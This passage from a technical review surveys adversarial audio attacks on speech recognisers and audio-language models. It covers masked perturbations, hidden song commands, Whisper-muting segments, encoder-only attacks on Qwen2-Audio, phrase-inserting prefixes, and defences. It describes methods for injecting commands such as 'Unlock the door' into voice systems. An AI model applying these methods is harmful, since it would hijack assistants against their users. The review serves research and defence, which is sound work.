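Their program multiplies the gradient at each time and frequency by a factor between 0 and 1 rather than using a masking loss. The factor falls to zero as the perturbation reaches its limit, and a tolerance, λ, sets how far above the threshold that limit lies. Before the attack starts, the program searches for the timing of the target sentence that best fits the existing sounds.

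The table shows results for speech after 500 steps. The word error rate is measured against the target sentence, and the audible excess is how far the perturbation rises above the threshold. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 10 · log₁₀ of the recording's power divided by the perturbation's power, so a higher figure means a weaker perturbation. Schönherr and colleagues calculated the SNR only for successful attacks.

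| Tolerance λ | Word error rate | Audible excess | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.1% | 10.11 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.53 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.49 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.05 dB | 19.4 dB |

The error rate can exceed 100% because Kaldi may add words. At a tolerance of 40 dB, 98 of 100 attacks on speech produced the exact target within 5,000 steps. Strict thresholds made the attack slower and less reliable, but rarely impossible.

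The perturbation is least noticeable at a tolerance of 20 dB when measured by SNR, but at zero when measured by the audible excess. The 27 listeners who rated sound quality gave zero a slightly higher average than 20 dB, but the difference was not significant. They rated the masked versions clearly above the version without thresholds and usually below the original. In a separate test, 22 people transcribed the clips with an error rate of about 12.6% whether or not the clips contained an attack, and nobody understood a hidden sentence.

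A later paper, *Dompteur* (2021), uses masking to defend against these attacks. It describes a speech recogniser that discards sounds people cannot hear, so an attacker has to use audible ones. A listening test confirmed that people could hear the perturbations made against this recogniser.

### From the loudspeaker to the microphone

All these attacks fed the sound file directly to the recogniser. When a loudspeaker plays the file, the microphone also picks up echoes from the walls and furniture. Engineers describe a room by its impulse response, the pattern of echoes that follows a single click. If the only echo has half the original strength and arrives 160 samples later, each recorded sample is the original sample plus half of the one 160 places earlier. The perturbation then overlaps with a delayed copy of itself, which can ruin the pattern that fooled the recogniser.

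Qin and colleagues simulated 1,000 rooms of different sizes and optimised the perturbation over random draws from them, a method called expectation over transformation. They first looked for a small perturbation that worked in one room. They then raised the L-infinity limit by 300 steps and required the perturbation to work in ten random rooms at once. Finally, they added the masking loss. The table gives results for 100 new simulated rooms.

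| Clip | Transcribed as intended | Listeners who heard noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 31.4% | 6% |
| Optimised for rooms | 63.0% | 100% |
| Optimised for rooms, then masked | 49.7% | 83% |

Neither Carlini and Wagner's examples nor the masked examples from the first experiment ever worked in these rooms. Optimising the examples for rooms solved most of that problem but made the noise obvious, and masking hid only part of the noise. For 19% of the clips, masking also destroyed the robustness to echoes.

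Echoes disrupt the masking much less. They strengthen or weaken the speech and the perturbation by about the same factor at each frequency, so a perturbation that starts below the threshold more or less stays below it. But the perturbation has to be larger to work in many different rooms, and the speech can mask only a limited amount. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples did not fully work when played through a real loudspeaker.

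### Songs with hidden commands

Two other groups succeeded with real loudspeakers by accepting much louder perturbations. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid voice commands in songs, limiting how much each sample could change. Kaldi recognised every command when they fed it the files directly, with an SNR of 14 to 18.6 dB. For playback, they added random noise during the search. They then played the songs 1.5 metres from a phone and passed its recordings to Kaldi, which recognised 60% to 96% of the words, depending on the loudspeaker and the command.

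The SNR in this second test was only 1.3 to 1.7 dB, so the perturbation had about 70% as much power as the song. On average, 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal, compared with 15% to 28% for the files made for direct input. Many blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and nobody recognised a command. Some of the songs also worked on iFLYTEK, a commercial recogniser whose internals Yuan and colleagues could not access. It always recognised "open the door", but its phone app never recognised "airplane mode on".

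In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) made DeepSpeech transcribe two pieces of music as short phrases. They limited the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which ordinary loudspeakers and microphones handle well, and optimised it over 615 recorded impulse responses and random noise. For each of six combinations of music and phrase, they found a perturbation that worked ten times out of ten, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio. The SNR ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, at which the perturbation is almost as powerful as the music.

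Modelling the echoes allowed a much quieter perturbation. For "hello world" hidden in a Bach cello suite, the attack reached an SNR of 9.3 dB with the impulse responses and −4.2 dB without them, so omitting them required about 22 times as much perturbation power.

Yakura and Sakuma call their examples almost unnoticeable, but between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal. None could make out the phrase unaided, and at most 8% chose it correctly from a list of eight. Hiding the phrase achieves much less than making the perturbation inaudible, but it may be enough for an attacker who hides a command in a song, since people put up with bad speakers and poor radio signals.

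*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) combined a masking loss with simulated rooms and reported attacks that worked through a real loudspeaker while being "virtually imperceptible". *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) had less success with a perturbation optimised over more than 700 simulated rooms and played from a portable speaker to a laptop. The best version produced the exact target in 4 of 10 playbacks, and people still heard it as noise.

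Protopopov was surprised that masking improved the success rate, which was zero without it. The masked version also took 11.5 hours to compute instead of one hour, so the longer search may explain some of the improvement.

### Measures in 2025 and 2026

Audio researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the L-infinity norm. In 2022, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* still used L-infinity and L2 budgets, and measured audibility with SNR and an automatic speech-quality score. According to the paper, nobody knew how closely these measures followed human hearing.

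Several recent papers set the budget by SNR. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, require at least 20 dB, so the perturbation has at most 1% of the speech's power. They argue that the ear responds to energy rather than to the size of individual samples. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tests recognisers at several SNR levels. SNR improves on peak amplitude in one respect, because a single large sample no longer decides the result. But it adds up energy over a stretch of sound, so noise during a vowel counts the same as noise in a pause.

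Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, shape the perturbation with a masking threshold and limit its total energy with an L2 budget. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) uses much the same masking loss as Qin and colleagues, but adds perturbations to recordings to prevent voice cloning.

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) builds the masking threshold into an L-infinity norm. It divides the perturbation's amplitude at each time and frequency by the largest amplitude the threshold allows there, and takes the largest ratio as the norm. If the threshold allows an amplitude of 100 at one point and 2 at another, a perturbation with amplitudes of 50 and 1 at those points has a norm of 0.5. The attacker can still keep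 the perturbation within the budget by clipping each value separately, as with pixels, but each value now has its own limit.

A threshold is only a model of hearing. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers compare music clips with altered versions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the listeners' ranking, signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) scored 0.26 and an existing model of hearing scored 0.31. A network they trained on perceptual differences scored 0.65. However, their alterations included changes of pitch and speed, which SNR was not designed to measure, and the noise they added was random rather than designed to fool a classifier.

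Some attacks generate new audio instead of adding noise to the waveform. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) does this by altering a network's internal representation of the speech and generating audio from the result. A small shift in timing could change many samples by a large amount without sounding different, so a limit on the change to each sample would be a poor guide to what a listener hears. The paper includes a human study and warns that automatic measures alone cannot establish that such a change is imperceptible.

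## Attacks on Whisper and speech-enabled language models

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, works differently from DeepSpeech, which scores letters frame by frame. Whisper's encoder converts up to 30 seconds of audio into a sequence of vectors. Its decoder then writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using both the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written. Context can therefore make up for unclear sound, but an early error can affect everything after it.

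Whisper's decoder starts from special tokens that specify the language and the task, either transcription or translation into English. It stops when it produces a token that marks the end of the text, so an attacker who can make it produce this token before any text gets an empty transcript.

### Robust to noise but not to attacks

OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, and it copes well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether Whisper also withstands adversarial perturbations. They ran PGD on 75 audiobook clips with L-infinity budgets of 0.0015 and 0.005, on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1. These budgets let each sample change by up to about 49 and 164 steps out of 32,768, and the average signal-to-noise ratios were 49 and 38 dB.

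The table gives word error rates for four multilingual Whisper models and for a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit trained only on audiobooks. The white noise had the same power as the speech.

| Model (parameters) | Clean | White noise | PGD, 0.0015 | PGD, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain (165 million) | 2.4% | 89.1% | 81.6% | 93.0% |
| Whisper base (74 million) | 3.4% | 77.9% | 96.7% | 102% |
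| Whisper small (244 million) | 2.0% | 52.0% | 77.4% | 89.8% |
| Whisper medium (769 million) | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.3% | 63.3% |
| Whisper large (1,550 million) | 1.6% | 32.6% | 38.8% | 49.2% |

For the large model, the smaller perturbation did slightly more damage than white noise with about 80,000 times as much power. Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model are similar in size and in accuracy on clean speech. Whisper small made far fewer errors in white noise, but the two were almost equally vulnerable to PGD. Training on a huge dataset had evidently made Whisper robust to noise but not to attacks.

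Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper transcribe 17 clips as one fixed sentence, using a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. The first token was the hardest to change, so they gave it twice the weight of the others. The attack produced the exact sentence for 53% to 100% of the clips, depending on the model. It needed much more noise against the largest model, with an average SNR of 26.6 dB, compared with around 40 dB for the English-only models.

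Since Whisper tolerates random noise, Olivier and Raj tried randomised smoothing as a defence, adding Gaussian noise to each recording before transcription. This cut the base model's word error rate from 90.3% to 35.6% under a PGD attack with an SNR of 35 dB, but raised it from 3.4% to 9.6% on clean speech. Stronger smoothing noise made both error rates worse.

### One signal for many recordings

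These attacks take minutes of computation for each clip and need the whole recording in advance. A universal perturbation avoids both requirements, because the attacker computes one signal beforehand and uses it on many recordings. The search minimises the average loss over a set of training recordings x:

minimise over δ: average of loss(x + δ, target), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker then tests δ on recordings that were not in the training set. Olivier and Raj used this method to attack Whisper's language detection. From 70 sentences in seven languages, they computed a 30-second signal that pushed Whisper medium towards detecting Serbian. On new sentences, it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points at an SNR of almost 40 dB. Perturbations made for individual recordings caused more errors, with error rates above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training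 data. The output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true and false languages.

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, put the universal signal before the speech instead of on top of it. For each of eight Whisper models, they searched for a 0.64-second segment that makes the end-of-text marker the most likely first token, whatever speech follows. After each step of the search, they clipped every sample to a magnitude of at most 0.02. On new audiobook clips, these segments produced an empty transcript 97.8% to 99.7% of the time, while a random segment had no effect.

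The attack failed mainly on long recordings. For the medium model, the clips it failed to silence averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the clips it silenced. It still cut the transcripts of the unsilenced clips to an average of 25 words. The segments also silenced at least 92% of clips from TED talks, BBC television and volunteers' recordings.

Raina and colleagues describe the segment as an acoustic version of the end-of-text marker, but their translation results fit this description less well. Whisper also uses this marker to end translations, yet when they set the medium model to translate foreign speech into English, the segment silenced only 10% to 51% of clips, depending on the language. For the larger models, the segment's effect therefore seems to depend partly on the task, the language or both.

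The limit of 0.02 also means something different from an image budget. The pixels of a perturbed photograph line up with those of the original, so the L-infinity norm measures how far apart the two images are. Putting a segment in front of a recording shifts all the speech by 10,240 samples, so a sample-by-sample comparison with the original would give a large distance even if the segment were silent. The limit therefore applies only to the segment, where it controls loudness but not what the segment sounds like. A quietly spoken word or a hiss could satisfy it. Raina and colleagues rely on the segment being short and quieter than normal speech, and expect it to sound like static.

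Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tried to make the segment less noticeable. For two small Whisper models, they could reduce the amplitude limit to about a quarter of its original value and the length to about 0.4 seconds before the attack lost much of its strength. In one test at the lower limit, the attack still silenced 80% of clips on one model and 95% on the other. They judged audibility by amplitude and length and did not test it with listeners.

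They also tried rewarding the end-of-text marker anywhere in the first few tokens, so that Whisper might write a little before stopping. How well this worked is unclear, because the paper's two sets of results conflict and the search did not converge for the larger model.

### Why targeted audio attacks rarely transferred

An attacker who cannot see inside a commercial recogniser depends on perturbations transferring from another model. In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) concluded that such transfer was unlikely for audio perturbations found by optimisation. In their experiments, these perturbations did not transfer even between two models with the same design, training data, settings and random seed. They attributed this to small variations in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation, which can give the two models different decision boundaries.

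The survey mentions one exception, the *CommanderSong* attack, which transferred from Kaldi to iFLYTEK. Abdullah and colleagues suspect iFLYTEK was using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. The attack did not work on DeepSpeech.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, argue that targeted audio attacks transfer badly because the target is so precise. They tested this idea from both directions:

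- On CIFAR-10, they made the target more precise by dictating not only the network's top class but also its second choice, third choice and so on. As they dictated more choices, transfer fell from above 30% to about 10%, while success on the source network stayed above 95%.
- On speech, they made the target less precise by asking only for the word "But" in front of the correct transcript. Between five small recognisers, this attack transferred 18% of the time on average, whereas Abdullah and colleagues had measured 0% for whole sentences.

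### Self-supervised pretraining

Many newer recognisers start with self-supervised pretraining, which makes whole-sentence attacks transfer much better. In this stage, a network learns from recordings without transcripts, typically by predicting hidden parts of the audio. Developers then fine-tune the network on a smaller set of transcribed speech. Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Data2Vec are well-known models of this kind.

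Olivier and colleagues attacked Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT together, and used a third model to choose the version of each perturbation most likely to transfer. They made 85 examples, each with another audiobook sentence as its target, at an average SNR of 30 dB. They ran these files through twelve other recognisers and scored each transcript as 100% minus its word error rate against the target.

Six recognisers pretrained on similar audiobooks scored between 50% and 81%. Two with different pretraining data scored about 20%. The four with no self-supervised pretraining scored 6% to 8%, although the perturbations still caused many errors in their transcripts.

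These recognisers differ in other ways too, so Olivier and colleagues compared versions of Wav2Vec2 with and without pretraining. They scored the transcripts by character, a measure on which two unrelated sentences score 15% to 20%. Attacks made on one well-trained pretrained version and tried on another scored 25% to 46%. When tried on versions without pretraining, attacks from these pretrained versions scored only 4% to 8%. Attacks made on versions without pretraining scored 2% to 3% on the pretrained ones. The lower accuracy of the versions without pretraining does not explain the difference, because pretrained versions with similarly high error rates were still vulnerable.

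Olivier and colleagues base their explanation on the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Speech is so redundant that people can follow it with most of its frequencies filtered out. Two recognisers trained only to transcribe can therefore rely on different cues. Pretraining a network to predict hidden audio requires it to learn as many cues as possible, so two pretrained networks should share more of them. This is plausible, but Olivier's team did not measure the overlap directly.

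### An attack through the encoder alone

Audio-language models can answer questions about a recording or respond to a spoken request. They combine an audio encoder with a large language model, which takes the encoder's output and a text prompt as input. Developers often reuse a public encoder, so an attacker may know the encoder even when the language model is secret.

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model that uses an encoder from Whisper, in four steps:

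1. They used a speech synthesiser to say the target phrase.
2. They ran this recording through the encoder and saved the resulting sequence of vectors.
3. They searched for one perturbation that, when added to any speech, makes the encoder produce vectors pointing in nearly the same directions.
4. They tested it on the full model with new recordings.

The search doesn't use the language model, so it needed half the memory and each step ran 3.7 times as fast. The L-infinity limit was 0.02, four times the larger limit in Olivier and Raj's PGD tests. The table gives the share of 1,000 clips per dataset that the full model transcribed as the target phrase. For "Hey Qwen", Ziv and colleagues also accepted similar spellings of the name.

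| Target phrase | Bank customers' requests | Audiobooks | One-word commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% |
| "Unlock the door" | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| "I will delete your data" | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% |
| Random noise, any target | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ziv and colleagues warn that one perturbation could threaten every product built on the same encoder. But they tested only Qwen2-Audio, and fine-tuning the encoder may change it enough to stop the attack. They suggest defences at the encoder, such as adversarial training or a detector for unusual vectors, but did not test any.

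### Attacking speech as people talk

A universal perturbation can disrupt live speech because the attacker prepares it in advance, but it stays the same whatever the speaker says. Xie and colleagues tried to tailor the perturbation to the speech by predicting the speaker's next words. Their program records the first few seconds, transcribes them, and uses the language model Llama 3 8B to continue the sentence. A smaller network then generates a three-second perturbation from the recording, the transcript and the prediction in a single pass.

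With one second of listening and no delay, this attack raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate from 2% to 35.6% at an SNR of 20 dB. Without text, the same network raised it to 15.2%. But a real attack must have some delay, because the program takes about 0.6 seconds to produce the perturbation. With a half-second delay, the error rate was 16.3% with text and 19.6% without. Averaged over all the tests with a delay of half a second or one second, the text raised the error rate by only about 2.5 percentage points.

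The quality of the predictions doesn't seem to explain even the large gain. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predicted words with a transcript of what the speaker said next, the attack usually became weaker. They also report that their method beat PGD even when PGD had access to the entire recording. PGD could in principle have found the same perturbations, so their PGD search was probably weak.

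As research on pretraining would suggest, perturbations made for Wav2Vec2 transferred to HuBERT, raising its error rate from about 2% to as much as 19%, but had almost no effect on Whisper. Xie and colleagues leave loudspeaker playback and attacks on defended models to future work.

Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) returned to universal segments in *GhostPrefix* and made them work through a loudspeaker. A perturbation added on top of speech often has to line up with it exactly, which an attacker can't arrange without knowing when someone will speak. Their segment plays before the speech or in a pause. While searching for the segment, they put random lengths of silence around it so that its effect would not depend on exact timing.

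They tested three kinds of segment on open models from four families, including Whisper and Wav2Vec2, with these average results when they supplied the sound files directly:

- Segments that insert a chosen phrase before an otherwise normal transcript succeeded 97.6% of the time on 13 models. The rest of the transcript differed by about 8% of its words from what the model would have written without the attack.
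- Segments that replace the whole transcript with a chosen sentence succeeded 93.4% of the time on eight models.
- Segments that only disrupt the transcript raised the word error rate to 118% on the same eight models.

Attacks played through a loudspeaker succeeded 91.5% of the time at inserting a phrase and 89.5% of the time at replacing the transcript. Success rates were lowest in a moving car, at 73% to 83%.

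To disguise these segments, Liu and colleagues started from a phone notification or a car horn and limited how far each sample could move from that sound. The L-infinity norm here measures similarity to a sound the attacker chose, not to the speech under attack. The disguise only partly worked. Listeners rated the segments between 2.4 and 2.9 for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.1 for real environmental sounds.

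In one demonstration, a segment inserted "Give me a wrong answer" before a question about the capital of the United States, and a voice assistant built on Whisper answered "Albuquerque". Zoom's transcription of the same conversation did not contain the inserted phrase. This is better evidence that the attack did not transfer to Zoom's recogniser than that the segment is hard to notice, which is the conclusion Liu and colleagues draw. They computed each segment with full access to the target model and left transfer to commercial services for later study.

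They give no success rates against defences, but report that short clicks or claps during the segment noticeably weakened the attack. They also note that a universal segment has to be reused, so a service that receives many recordings could look for the same sound at the start of each. A recogniser could also run two different kinds of decoder and reject a transcript when their outputs differ.

### Defences and the voice-conversion attack

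*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) provides the most useful comparison of defences, testing six attacks on Whisper small. The paper's own attack uses methods from voice conversion, software that makes one person's speech sound like another's. It changes a network's internal representation of the speech by at most 10% of its overall size, then uses a speech generator to turn the result back into sound. It does not limit the change to any audio sample.

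Because such different attacks can't be compared using a norm, the researchers required each one to meet the same minimum scores on automatic measures of speech quality. The table gives word error rates on audiobook clips for four of the six attacks. AudioPure uses a diffusion model to clean the recording, and the next three defences in the table also process it before transcription.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | BIM with momentum | Muting segment | Voice conversion |
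|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 77.7% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 16.2% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 27.3% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 39.2% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 32.3% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| PVP Vote | 4.8% | 45.6% | 76.1% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

The muting segment was the strongest attack on the undefended model but among the easiest to stop. Even a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, brought the error rate close to normal. Wong and Shen also found that such a filter weakened their segment, but that a standard telephone compression method had no effect on it. Adversarial training worked better than Abdullah and colleagues expected in 2020. They argued that it would make recognisers less accurate for ordinary users, but here it added only about one percentage point to the error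 rate on clean speech.

None of these defences worked well against the voice-conversion attack. Passing speech through the generator without trying to fool Whisper gave an error rate of only 6.6%, so poor sound quality does not explain Whisper's errors under attack. Ten volunteers could not tell the altered clip from the original in 86% of pairs, and they transcribed the altered speech with an error rate of 5.5%. The attack also transferred from Whisper small to Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, with error rates of about 40%. It still worked after playback through a loudspeaker, where the error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered speech.

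The researchers computed all six attacks on Whisper small without any defences, so the table shows how the defences perform against attackers who do not know about them. A filter that stops an existing muting segment might not stop a new one that an attacker computed with the filter in place. Many image defences failed in this way once Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to them.
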